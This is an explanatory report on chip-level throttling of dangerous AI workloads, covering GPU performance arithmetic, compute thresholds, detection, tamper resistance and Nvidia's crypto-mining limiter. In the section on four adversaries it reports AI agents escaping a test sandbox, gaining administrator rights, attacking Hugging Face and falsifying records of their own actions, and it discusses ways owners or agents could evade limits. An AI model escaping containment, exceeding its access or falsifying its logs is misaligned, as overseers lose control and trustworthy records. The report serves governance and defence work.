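# Throttling dangerous AI workloads at the accelerator: mechanisms, threat models and trade-offs

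## How an accelerator runs a model, and where it can be slowed

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of machine learning in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. The same GPU can train or run a chatbot, simulate the weather or render a video game, and it normally runs each workload as fast as it can. Throttling a computation means slowing it without stopping it. Some engineers and policy researchers have proposed chips that would throttle workloads classed as dangerous, such as training a very large model without permission, and run other work at full speed.

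Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue for chips that run AI at full speed until there is a reason to slow it. This is less blunt than export rules, which cap the computing power of the chips a firm may sell to certain countries and so fix the limit before the chip leaves the factory. It is also less blunt than a remote off-switch, which stops everything on the chip, including harmless work. How selective the throttling can be depends on how a GPU spends its time, because cutting a resource slows only the work limited by that resource.

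### The parts of a GPU

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses the example of the A100, a data-centre GPU with 108 cores (NVIDIA calls them "streaming multiprocessors"), each with its own schedulers and arithmetic units. Some of these units are general-purpose. Others, the matrix units or "tensor cores", only multiply small blocks of numbers, say four by four, and add up the results. The matrix units provide most of the speed. Course slides titled *Scaling on GPUs* put them at hundreds of trillions of operations per second and the general-purpose units at tens of trillions. The A100's peak is 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers.

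Those units get their data from memory. The A100 has up to 80 GB of main memory, which sits outside the processor and delivers at most 2,039 GB per second. From there, data pass through the L2 cache, 40 MB of faster memory that all the cores share, and then into a small, faster store inside each core. This store is called "shared memory" because the threads running on that core share it. The A100 also exchanges data with other chips. Its data sheet, which University of Maryland course slides reproduce, lists 600 GB per second for NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between GPUs, and 64 GB per second for the ordinary PCIe connection.

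### Arithmetic or data movement

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. One of NVIDIA's examples is a layer that takes in 1,024 numbers and puts out 4,096. Its weights (the parameters learned in training) form a table of about 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB at two bytes each. To process one input, the chip uses each weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes 8.4 million FLOP for 8.4 million bytes moved, or 1 FLOP per byte.

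If the chip processes 512 inputs together, the arithmetic grows 512-fold, to 4.3 billion FLOP. The traffic grows only to 13.6 MB, because the chip fetches the weights once for all the inputs. The extra bytes are the inputs and outputs. The ratio of arithmetic to traffic, called arithmetic intensity, rises to 315 FLOP per byte.

At the A100's peak rates, the single input needs 0.03 microseconds of arithmetic and 4.1 microseconds of data movement. The batch of 512 inputs needs 13.8 microseconds of arithmetic and 6.7 microseconds of data movement. A GPU does both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. The single input is therefore limited by data movement ("memory-bound"), and the batch is limited by arithmetic ("compute-bound").

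The roofline model puts this into one formula, which *RooflineBench* (2026) gives in this form, with slightly different symbols:

P = min(C, I × B)

P is the attainable speed in FLOP per second, C the chip's peak arithmetic rate, I the arithmetic intensity of the computation and B the memory bandwidth. On a graph of speed against intensity, speed rises while bandwidth is the limit, then stays flat at the peak rate. It levels off at an intensity of C divided by B, which is 153 FLOP per byte for the A100. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a figure of about 298 for the A100's successor, the H100. A computation at 200 FLOP per byte is therefore compute-bound on the A100 and memory-bound on the H100. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives this shift as one reason why performance is hard to predict across GPU generations. The same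 shift would make a throttle tuned for one generation behave differently on the next.

A throttle lowers C or B. The formula then gives these times for the layer, in microseconds:

| Inputs processed together | Full speed | Half the arithmetic rate | Half the memory bandwidth | A quarter of the memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| 512 | 13.8 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 26.7 |

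Halving the arithmetic rate doubles the time the large batch takes but doesn't affect the single input. If the bandwidth is halved instead, the single input takes twice as long and the large batch is unaffected. The large batch starts to slow down only when bandwidth is cut to a quarter, because until then it has bandwidth to spare.

These are idealised figures. How To Scale Your Model puts the real ceiling of an H100 at 80 to 85 per cent of the advertised peak, and arithmetic and data movement never overlap perfectly. NVIDIA also describes a third case, in which a job is too small to keep the chip busy and waits for each result before starting the next operation. C and B have little effect on such a job's speed, but a longer delay on every memory access would slow it down.

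### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing an answer (inference) has two phases. In prefill, the model passes all the prompt's tokens through each layer together, like the 512 inputs above. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. It needs each token before it can start the next, so a single conversation gives each layer one input per step.

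For a large layer, the intensity is roughly equal to the number of tokens that share one fetch of the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* uses this to derive a threshold of 240 tokens on Google's TPU v5e accelerator. Prompts usually run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so prefill easily exceeds the threshold, while decode for one user falls far below it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Hardware* gives the example of a model with a billion parameters on a consumer GPU. The arithmetic for one token takes 12 microseconds but reading the weights takes 2.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

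Operators recover some of that waste by decoding for many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Getting past the threshold this way would take 240 simultaneous conversations on the TPU v5e, which is hard to arrange outside bulk processing. Batching does not help with attention, the operation that relates each new token to the earlier ones, because attention reads intermediate results saved in a "KV cache" and every conversation has its own cache. For LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB of cache, against 26 GB for the weights. If T new tokens attend to S tokens, the intensity of attention is S × T / (S + T). In prefill, S and T are equal, so the intensity is T/2, which is high for any long prompt. In decode, T is 1, so the intensity is about 1 however many users there are. *Language Models Can Control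 Their Own Attention* (2026) likewise describes the attention read as memory-bound at any batch size.

How To Scale Your Model combines the two parts in an estimate of the time for one decode step:

time = n × K / B + max(2 × n × N / C, W / B)

Here n is the number of conversations, K the size of each one's cache, N the number of parameters and W their size in bytes. Cutting bandwidth always slows decode, because the attention term depends on bandwidth at any n. Cutting the arithmetic rate slows decode only when n is large. The rule that decode is memory-bound therefore works well for small batches but is less accurate for a busy server.

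Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, add that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers. A chip in such a data centre may do only one of the two for long stretches. They also single out diffusion models, which generate a whole image at once and then refine it, because these need more arithmetic rather than more memory or faster links. A limit aimed at language-model decode would probably not slow diffusion models.

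### A training step

Training changes the parameters in a cycle that repeats many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model and compares the output with the right answers. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer back to the first and computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Both passes consist mainly of matrix multiplications over very large batches, so they are compute-bound.

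Large models train on many chips, which have to exchange results. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) describes the most common arrangement, in which every chip holds a copy of the model and receives a different share of the batch. The chips compute their gradients separately, combine them over the links, and apply the same update to their copies. The update processes each parameter separately and does little arithmetic on each, so it is one of the elementwise operations that NVIDIA classes as memory-limited. Every chip waits for the combined gradient, so one slow chip delays the whole group.

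Engineers can also divide the work by giving each chip different layers, or by splitting single layers across several chips. Lockwood notes in *llm training* that the second method typically stays inside one server, where the links are fast, because it needs so much communication.

A forward pass in training and the prefill of a long prompt look much the same on the roofline, which is why Ma and Patterson call prefill "similar to training". Any cut in arithmetic speed that slows training will therefore slow prefill too, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow training and spare inference. Training differs from inference in its backward pass, weight update, regular exchange of gradients, and memory use. For a model of 13 billion parameters, How To Scale Your Model estimates that training takes about 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for optimizer state and 2.5 TB for intermediate results,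 spread over many chips. Inference with the same model needs 26 GB for the weights, plus the caches.

### Where a limit can bite

Clock speed is the simplest thing to change. A slower core clock lowers the arithmetic rate of the whole chip, so it most affects training, prefill and any other program that keeps the cores busy. A moderate cut barely slows small-batch decode. Main memory has its own clock, and slowing that one affects small-batch decode more than training or prefill.

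Switching off cores also lowers the arithmetic rate, and it is just as indiscriminate. Ma and Forzani found in simulation that it slowed nearly every program they tried, including graphics and scientific code. Restricting only the matrix units would in principle be more selective, since programs that do not multiply matrices would lose nothing, while AI work would have to run on units about a tenth as fast. Physics and engineering codes that rely on matrix multiplication would also slow down. Ma and Forzani also warn that throttling individual units inside a core means redesigning the core, which costs far more than changing the memory system.

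The L2 cache speeds up work that uses the same data repeatedly. A core multiplies large matrices in tiles that fit into its own small memory, and with 128 by 128 tiles it performs only 64 FLOP for each byte it fetches. If every byte came from main memory, the A100 could reach at most about 130 trillion FLOP per second, or 42 per cent of its peak. It does better because neighbouring cores need many of the same bytes and find them in the L2 cache. Shrinking the cache therefore slows training and prefill. Decode reads each weight only once per step, so a smaller cache slows it little, but a longer delay on each cache access can slow it considerably.

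Cutting memory bandwidth first slows decode, parameter updates and the many simple operations that do little arithmetic per byte. Plenty of ordinary software also does little arithmetic per byte.

Slowing the links between chips hurts work that spans many chips, such as large-scale training, but does not affect a program running on one chip. How To Scale Your Model gives a two-chip example in which a matrix multiplication stays compute-bound only if the dimension split between the chips exceeds 8,755. Halving the link's speed doubles that threshold to about 17,500. Inference with very large models also uses links, but messages during decode are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson judge that latency matters more there than bandwidth. A cap on link bandwidth would therefore slow training more than decode, at least while batches stay small.

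### Rule, detector, trigger, limiter

GPUs already throttle themselves. NVIDIA's documentation page *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists the reasons a chip may lower its own clocks. They include a cap on power draw, a processor or memory temperature above its limit, and an external "power brake" signal, for example from the server's power supply. In the more drastic cases, the hardware cuts the core clocks by a factor of two or more. A power cap also affects some workloads more than others. Lockwood, in *From Splitwise*, quotes a study of split inference in which prefill used the GPU's power budget efficiently and decode did not, so a lower cap should slow prefill first.

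Protection against heat has the four parts that any throttling scheme needs: a rule (stay below the maximum temperature), a detector (the temperature sensor), a trigger (the signal that the reading is too high) and a limiter (the circuit that slows the clock). In a scheme against dangerous workloads, the rule and the detector are much harder to build. The rule has to define a kind of computation, perhaps training above a certain size, and no sensor measures that directly. The detector might be a circuit on the chip, software that examines telemetry (the chip's readings of its own power, temperature and memory use), or a human inspector. The trigger might be a signed message from an authority, or the expiry of a licence that the chip needs to run at full speed.

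The detector and the limiter can fail separately. A detector raises a false alarm when it mistakes permitted work for forbidden work, and improving the limiter will not fix that. A limiter causes collateral slowdown when it slows other programs along with its target, even if the detector was right. Ma and Forzani design only the limiter and treat detection as a separate, unsolved problem.

The other addition is protection against tampering. An owner has little reason to disable a thermal limit, because it protects the chip from damage. Someone running a dangerous workload does have a reason to disable a limit on it, and may control the software and have physical access to the machine. Ma and Forzani propose giving the limiter no interface that software can reach, requiring a cryptographic check on any external trigger, and protecting the path from trigger to limiter as strongly as the limiter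 itself. They assume, but do not test, that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip.

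## What could count as a dangerous workload, and who would evade the limit

Nobody has yet written a rule for dangerous workloads that a chip could apply by itself. Lawmakers and policy researchers have defined these workloads by the amount of compute, the kind of computation, who runs it and where, whether the operator has declared it or has permission, and how the model behaves. They mostly wrote these definitions for laws and treaties, where an official can ask questions and read documents. A chip can count its own operations and measure its own power draw, but it has no information about what the other chips in the building are doing or what the results are for.

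### The amount of compute

The simplest definition counts the FLOP used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends this count as an indirect measure of danger because it is objective and a regulator can act on it before the model exists. Tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they also count FLOP because they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

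The best-known legal thresholds are American and European. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Neither the order nor the Act made training above its threshold illegal, and both relied on figures that developers report themselves.

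These numbers are enormous compared with what one chip can do. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might make useful work of about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At this rate, one chip needs 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly 8,000 years. The same sum for other thresholds gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule that uses the number | Time for one chip | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
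|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Reporting under the rescinded US order | 7,900 years | 32,000 |
| 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties under the EU AI Act | 790 years | 3,200 |
| 10^24 | Ban on new training in Scher and colleagues' draft | 79 years | 320 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of older models in the same draft | 7.9 years | 32 |
| 10^22 | Monitoring in the same draft | 290 days | 3 to 4 |

A chip that works at this rate for five years performs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No limit on a single chip's count could therefore catch a training run of that size, which takes a cluster months. A chip that serves a chatbot also accumulates a large count over the years, so even a perfect counter would not show whether the operations belonged to one training run, a hundred small ones or none.

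The US order had a separate test for clusters, which according to Ansari covered cloud companies hosting clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had network links above 100 gigabits per second. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their peak rate, enough to reach 10^26 useful FLOP in about a month. Each chip can report its own speed, but someone who can see the whole cluster has to add the speeds up. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a much lower threshold and would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work on a job together or share links faster than 25 gigabits per second.

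They chose 16 partly because of how long so few chips would take. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Using 8-bit numbers at half the peak rate, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Each chip would then run about two and a half times as fast as the table assumes, but one chip would still need 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Because speed depends on the number format, a rule also has to define how it counts operations. The draft treaty counts the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

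If a throttle cut every chip to an eighth of its speed, a developer could still reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days by using about 257,000 chips instead of 32,000, or could keep the 32,000 and wait two years. The throttle makes the run more expensive, and how much that matters depends on how hard it is to get more chips.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse measure of ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament. A threshold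 built into a chip's circuits could not be changed, and letting regulators change it would require an update channel, which an adversary might attack.

Developers could also appear to stay below the limit by presenting one large training run as several smaller ones. Ansari describes an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, BLOOM's developers could have presented that run as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each.

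### Training or inference

Another approach is to restrict training, whatever its size, and leave inference alone. The draft treaty combines this idea with thresholds. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep using existing models. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

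The treaty's technical body could also restrict the chips themselves. The draft mentions limits on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the links between chips, all intended to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. As the roofline arithmetic showed, cutting arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth would also slow the inference that the treaty means to allow. Limits on links look more selective, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly describes such limits as promising and harder to fool than other high-level measurements, but with numerous drawbacks.

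A chip can measure some physical signs of training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine standard readings to detect it, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, and disguised training still has to use the energy for that arithmetic. The paper's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy across all runs, though it did worse on the hardest disguises. The readings contain no training data or model weights, so they cannot show what the model is learning.

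Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference harder to draw. A model writes answers to problems, which is ordinary inference, then a program scores them and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a model with N parameters, generating one token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it takes about 6N, including 4N for the backward pass. If the developer learns from every answer, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. If it generates eight answers for each one it learns from, generation is 73 per cent. Generation probably takes an even larger share of the time, because decoding leaves the arithmetic units idle for much of it.

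Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning. That definition may be clear enough for a law, but it doesn't help a chip detect reinforcement learning. A developer can generate the model's answers on one group of chips and compute the updates on another, and the generating chips then do the same work as chips that serve a chatbot. Slowing only the updates would also have a limited effect. If generation takes 70 per cent of the time and a throttle makes the updates four times slower, the whole run takes 1.9 times as long.

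Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Ansari quotes an estimate that it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training and is too widespread for regulators to track. For a model at the EU threshold, 1 per cent is 10^23 FLOP, or 32 chips running for 90 days. The draft treaty sets its lower limit at this level for existing models, because anyone can download the weights of many of them. Its drafters think preventing large modifications is still feasible.

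Even perfect detection of fine-tuning would not show whether a workload should be restricted, because a hospital adapting a model to its own records runs the same kind of computation as someone removing a model's safety training. Under the draft treaty, people would make such distinctions through a technical body that could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

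The biggest gap in a rule against training is harm done by a finished model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference. Models have improved since, and the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. Ansari adds that a model can gain ability during use, for example by reasoning for longer or by choosing the best of many answers, and a threshold on training compute does not count those gains.

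### The operator, the location and permission

Some rules depend on who is running a computation and where, rather than on the computation itself. Export rules, for example, may allow a chip in one country and forbid it in another. A chip can supply some of the evidence needed to apply such rules. It can prove which chip it is with a secret key installed at the factory. It can also help establish its location by answering a challenge from a server at a known place, which times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

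None of this identifies the person using the chip. A company on another continent can rent computing time on a chip without the chip moving. Cloud companies can check their customers' identities, as the US order required for foreign customers, but a customer refused by one company can try another. A firm with its own data centre has no cloud company to check it.

A rule based on permission shifts the burden of proof to the operator. Under the draft treaty, the parties would presume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without authorisation. Operators would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. A chip can easily check permission that takes the form of a digitally signed message. It is harder to check whether the operator told the truth when applying. An operator could declare inference and then train a model,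 and a valid signature would not reveal the change.

Scher and colleagues would therefore let inspectors rerun declared workloads and compare the results with the declaration. This takes extra computing time and access to code and data that companies and armies want to keep secret. A permission rule also produces its own kind of false alarm, because the throttle would slow harmless work by a lawful operator whose permit arrived late.

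### The model's behaviour

Ma and Forzani worry about a model that acts against its operators' wishes, which can't be identified by model size or phase of computation alone. Defining a dangerous workload by this behavior comes closest to the actual danger, but it is the hardest definition to apply on a chip. The chip performs the same matrix multiplications whether the model is writing a recipe or planning a break-in. All the relevant data pass through it, but a detector would have to work out what the numbers mean. Ma and Forzani say that on-chip detection therefore depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Alternatively, an outside authority could send the signed trigger, relying on people or software that read the model's text and commands.

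Because such evidence will often be uncertain, they favour a limit with many settings over an off-switch. An operator could slow a model slightly on a weak suspicion and severely on a strong one. The model would need more time for the same work, or the operator's system would have to switch to a smaller, weaker model to maintain its speed. Either would give people time to investigate. This argument is convincing for long tasks of thousands of steps, such as breaking into a network. It is weaker for harm that a single answer can cause, because that answer does as much damage if it takes eight times as long to arrive.

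### Four adversaries

How well a limit has to resist tampering depends on who wants to get around it. The main candidates differ in what they control:

| Adversary | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | Its own programs on rented chips | The host's operating system, the software that divides machines among customers, the hardware |
| Owner of the chips | All the software, the schedule of work, the building | The circuits, short of a physical attack |
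| State with a chip laboratory | Its data centres, plus tools that can alter single chips | Other countries' inspectors and records |
| AI agent with access to the host | Whatever software it has permission to use or can break into | Circuits that software cannot reach |

A cloud tenant is the easiest to limit, because the cloud company controls its access to the machine. The company can run the limiter in ordinary software and record the hours each customer uses. A tenant might disguise training as other work or divide a run among several cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching a divided run depends on each company recognising training on its own chips. Ansari adds that the companies would find it hard to catch such a run without sharing information.

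An owner can change all of that software. Rahman and Tajdari say telemetry is useful against an owner only if the hardware stops the owner from switching off, altering or faking the readings. Scher and colleagues note that owners can also decline to install new firmware, which makes it difficult to add controls to chips already sold. Ansari expects commercial firms to look for weaknesses mainly in software and licence checks, while well-funded groups in permissive countries could add some physical attacks using equipment sold on the open market. NVIDIA designed the H100's existing security features to separate customers who share a cloud, and RAND found that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

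A state can go further, since its laboratories can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips because each one needs individual work. The work is more manageable at a lower compute threshold, where fewer chips need altering. If altering one chip took an hour, the 32,000 chips for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than three and a half years of continuous work, while the 320 chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two weeks. The hour is an assumption, but the lower threshold requires a hundredth of the work at any pace. Ansari considers it a more serious threat that a state could plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would then appear in every chip of a production run.

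Ansari concludes that governments should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering, because it is unrealistic to make chips that resist a state perfectly. International nuclear inspections similarly aim to expose cheating rather than make it impossible. Inspectors would still have to understand the work being done in the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that states might blur the difference between training and inference, or split a large run among several small sites.

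When the suspect is an AI agent, the owner of the chips usually wants the limit enforced, so the owner can be trusted to control the trigger and guard the building. This is impossible when the owner is the suspect. But the agent works on the same computers as the software that supervises it. Ma and Forzani assume it may run code, rewrite its own low-level programs and use the operating system, perhaps with help from a human accomplice who has physical access.

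An incident in July 2026 showed how far agents can get in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents obtained administrator rights on the virtual machine that contained their test environment. They reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, draws on messages and transcripts. It reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's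 scoring program worked. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. These numbers are approximate because the researchers relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

The falsified records show why a detector should not depend on logs an agent can edit. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. On 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack. The company says the monitoring in its public products would have classed the agents' actions as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to the test. A throttle that OpenAI's staff had to trigger would not have slowed the attack, however well the chip protected the throttle.

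## Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

From February 2021 to October 2022, Nvidia sold gaming GPUs that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Games and most other programs still ran at full speed. Nvidia called the limit "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. It is a rare example of a throttle that a company aimed at one kind of computation, sold in volume, and had to defend against owners who wanted to remove it.

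Ethereum at that time paid people, called miners, to run a computation that secured its record of transactions. A miner's program guessed at the answer to a puzzle, and each guess took one run of a formula called a hash. A card that made more guesses per second earned more on average. Miners measure this speed, the hash rate, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that one RTX 3090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, could earn about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and gamers found cards sold out in stores.

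Nvidia responded on 18 February 2021 with a blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). It announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 (the software through which an operating system controls the GPU) would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50 per cent. The card went on sale a week later. Nvidia also launched separate cards for miners, without display outputs. Smith and Cutress saw a commercial motive in this. Used gaming cards had flooded the market after the previous mining boom and hurt Nvidia's sales, and gamers would not buy used cards that cannot drive a monitor.

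In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which carried an LHR label on the box. Wuebbling announced the change in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards already sold kept their full speed, and Nvidia had little choice about that because their owners could keep using an old driver.

### Why the target was easy to recognise

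Ethereum's mining algorithm, Ethash, was public, and every miner had to run it exactly because the network rejected any other result. Each hash requires reading 8,192 bytes, in 128-byte pieces from 64 scattered places in a table that had grown past 4 GB by 2021. The table is too big for the L2 cache, so nearly every read goes to main memory. The RTX 3060's memory delivers 360 GB per second, enough for about 44 MH/s. Testers measured 41.5 to 50 MH/s without the limit, and miners reached the upper end by running the memory faster than its rated speed.

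Mining is therefore memory-bound. Smith and Cutress's figures fit this. The RTX 3070 has about a fifth more cores than the RTX 3060 Ti but the same memory bandwidth, and it mined only slightly faster, at 62 MH/s compared with 60 MH/s. Few programs on a gamer's computer spend hours making scattered, fixed-size reads from one huge table, so a detector could look for that pattern.

Smith and Cutress thought Ethereum was easy to detect and worried more about the lock. Billy Tallis took the opposite view in the comments under their article. He compared Nvidia's task to writing an antivirus program, and expected it to work only because few people used gaming cards for other kinds of computing. Another reader replied that Nvidia needed to find just one memory pattern, and that a cryptocurrency can't change its algorithm without splitting into an old currency and a new one. That reader was right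 about Ethereum, which kept Ethash until it gave up mining.

The limiter also slowed mining of Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm, but its detector was too narrow to catch several other currencies. Miners could switch to those and run at full speed, though they usually earned less.

### What Nvidia said about the lock

Bryan Del Rizzo, who handled publicity for the RTX cards, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit (The Block, *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter*, 2021). Nvidia signed its drivers and firmware with a secret key, and the card refused versions without a valid signature. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told The Block that a bypass would therefore need an Nvidia employee with access to signed software.

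Nvidia did not say which "specific attributes" of mining its drivers detected, how the card slowed down, or how often the detector raised false alarms. Smith and Cutress could not tell whether the driver lowered the clock speed or kept part of the chip idle. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, worked out from miners' experiments that the detector also considered the machine's setup, which helped to identify miners but gave no information about the computation itself. It checked whether the card had a monitor attached and how wide its connection to the rest of the computer was. Mining rigs often hold many cards on narrow connections, because mining exchanges little data.

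Early evidence conflicted on whether the limiter ran in the card's firmware or in its driver. HotHardware's *Watch NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Nerfing In Real-Time* describes a video in which an RTX 3060 slowed down although its owner had installed no driver for it. HotHardware concluded that the detector was in the firmware. But an older Nvidia card was mining in the same machine and must have had a driver, so the test could not rule the driver out. Later events showed that a driver signed by Nvidia could lift the limit, whatever the firmware contributed.

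### Measured effects

In the video, the hash rate falls in stages from 41.5 MH/s to 36.7, then 33, and finally about 26. Shilov's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti* reports a test by the Chinese site Expreview in which the limit took effect at once on Nvidia's later revision of the card but only after some time on the original. It also gives a leaked figure for the RTX 3080 Ti. After Nvidia dropped the limit, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) compared an old and a new driver by mining Ethereum Classic on the same model.

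| Card | With the limit (MH/s) | Without it (MH/s) | Loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, original version | 26 | 41.5 | 37% | HotHardware |
| RTX 3060, revised version | 20 to 22 | about twice that | about 50% | Shilov |
| RTX 3080 Ti, before release | 58 | 112 to 120 in later tests | about 50% | Shilov |
| RTX 3080 Ti, Ethereum Classic | 75 | 103 | 27% | PC Gamer |

The revised cards lost close to the 50 per cent of mining speed that Nvidia had announced. The loss in PC Gamer's test may have been smaller because by 2022 several mining programs could recover some of the lost speed.

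Testers found that the limiter did not slow other work. In October 2021, the workstation builder Puget Systems compared two RTX 3070 cards from the same manufacturer, one with the limiter and one without. It ran six professional programs for video editing, 3D rendering and turning photographs into 3D models. The limited card was slightly faster, which Puget Systems attributed to ordinary variation between chips or some other small change. Expreview found that the revised RTX 3060 ran games as fast as the original.

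These results are encouraging, but they cover little of what a GPU can do. Puget Systems tested one card of each kind and ran no machine-learning programs. It also did not test scientific programs that make scattered reads from large tables, which seem the most likely to trigger a false alarm.

### How the limit gave way

The first report of a bypass was false. On 10 March 2021, an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of RTX 3060 cards mining at 45 MH/s, and gaming and cryptocurrency sites reported that Chinese miners had cracked the limit. The Block asked Chinese miners and pool operators, and none had seen a bypass. The account later explained that the cards had been mining Conflux, a currency Nvidia did not limit. The same cards mined Ethereum at 25 MH/s.

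Within days, Nvidia broke the limit itself by releasing driver 470.05, which lacked the complete throttling code, to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Notebookcheck reported that mining speed on the RTX 3060 rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the signature check did not help, because Nvidia had validly signed the driver. The driver also had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. Two things limited the damage: some checks still worked, and the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred.

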